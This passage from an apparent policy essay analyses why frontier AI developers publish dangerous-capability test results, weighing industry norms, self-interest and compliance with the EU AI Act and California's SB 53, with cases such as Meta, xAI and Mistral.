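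Some developers could already penalise a single company by excluding it from an arrangement for sharing security information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed, through the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum reported in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but did not say who had shared what. There is no public sign that they have ever excluded a member for hiding test results, or threatened to.

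So the reactions to lapses come mostly from individual researchers, politicians and campaign groups, and they rarely do the developer any visible harm. Companies sometimes improve afterwards, but it isn't clear in any of these cases that they did so because they expected other developers to react.

### Before and after the laws

Two laws took effect between the spring 2025 reports and the 2026 index. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, although the Commission could not fine developers for breaching them until August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

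OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were publishing detailed results before either date, so they cannot have started because these laws required it. They may have expected legislation, but that is a weaker reason to publish than a duty already in force.

The change at Meta is the best evidence that the laws made a difference. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute found major gaps in what Meta, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai disclosed about their risk assessments. By June 2026 Meta had published a long report on its new model, Muse Spark. The report included the unfavourable result that, without safeguards, the model met Meta's own "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. With safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower. SB 53 was in force by then, which is consistent with the law having caused the change. But Meta had also reorganised its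 leadership, and the index's reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to risk afterwards. It had refused to sign the EU's code, too, though the Act applies whether or not a company signs.

xAI's grades fell over the same period, which might seem to count against the law. But the model in question, Grok 4.1, came out in November 2025, before SB 53 took effect. It therefore says nothing about how xAI behaves under the Californian rules.

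Mistral is a better counterexample. It is based in the EU, signed the code of practice and promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework. By June 2026 it had published neither a framework nor any dangerous-capability results for its flagship, Mistral Large 3. This may not breach EU law, because the code mainly requires reports to the Commission, and only for models that pose systemic risk. The public and Mistral's rivals cannot tell whether it has reported in confidence.

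The laws seem to have had a clearer effect on companies' general policies than on their test results. According to the Future of Life Institute, all five American companies published fuller safety frameworks as the deadlines approached. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework that refers to both the Californian and the European law. But in the same months, the controlled trials disappeared from the leading companies' flagship reports. SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests, so dropping an expensive one does not necessarily violate the law.

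China offers a rough comparison because no binding national rule there requires tests for frontier dangers. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of discussions around a Chinese AI conference, found that the country's leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. Regulators concentrate on information security and content control. Companies that do only what the law requires would therefore publish little about biological weapons or hacking, as is the case for the Chinese companies in the index. Some people at the conference said American limits on chip exports had left laboratories with fewer resources for testing. A shortage of computing power could lead a company to run fewer tests, but it would hardly explain a failure to publish the results of tests already run.

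### Three explanations of present practice

One explanation is that a norm exists only among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three report regularly, their staff read one another's reports, and people at two of them objected when xAI published nothing. Companies have also copied one another's safety policies. But in a group this small, a single holdout would be a third of the members. None of the three has stopped publishing for long enough to show how the others would respond. The closest case is Google's three-week delay, and the other two did not visibly penalize Google for it.

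Another explanation is that each company discloses for its own reasons, such as publicity, influence over regulation or, for Anthropic, a promise that does not depend on what competitors do. This explains why the leaders continued to publish while half the industry did not, and perhaps why their reports differed so much in 2025. It is less convincing for xAI, which published nothing about Grok 4 until after the criticism and the new European duties. xAI then began publishing on time, probably because of something outside the company.

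The third possibility is that developers are mainly complying with the law. That fits the division between the American and Chinese companies, the improvement at Meta and the timing of xAI's late card, but it doesn't explain the leading developers' early reports. It also assumes that the law had a large effect in a short period when officials had hardly enforced it. Even California's suit against OpenAI relies on other laws.

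The most likely account combines the last two. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind began disclosing for their own reasons, with some imitation among them, and the law has since given Meta and xAI a reason to disclose more. There may also be a norm among the leaders, but the evidence for it is mostly imitation and a few critical posts. Across the industry, disclosure fails Calvert's adherence requirement because four of the nine companies in the index publish no results. Disclosure among the three leaders may meet that requirement, but nobody has shown that any of them discloses because of what the others do or how they would react.

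In the larger game that includes officials, a legal duty would be part of an institution only if developers expected officials to act on a missing evaluation and adjusted their reports accordingly. The Californian and European rules are too new, and there have been too few cases, to show that developers do this.

Better evidence may come if Congress overrides the state laws. Companies that publish only because of SB 53 would then probably cut back their reports, while those with private reasons to publish would continue much as before. If the leading companies share a norm of disclosure, they would also continue, but they would object when another company cut back and penalize it in a way its managers noticed.
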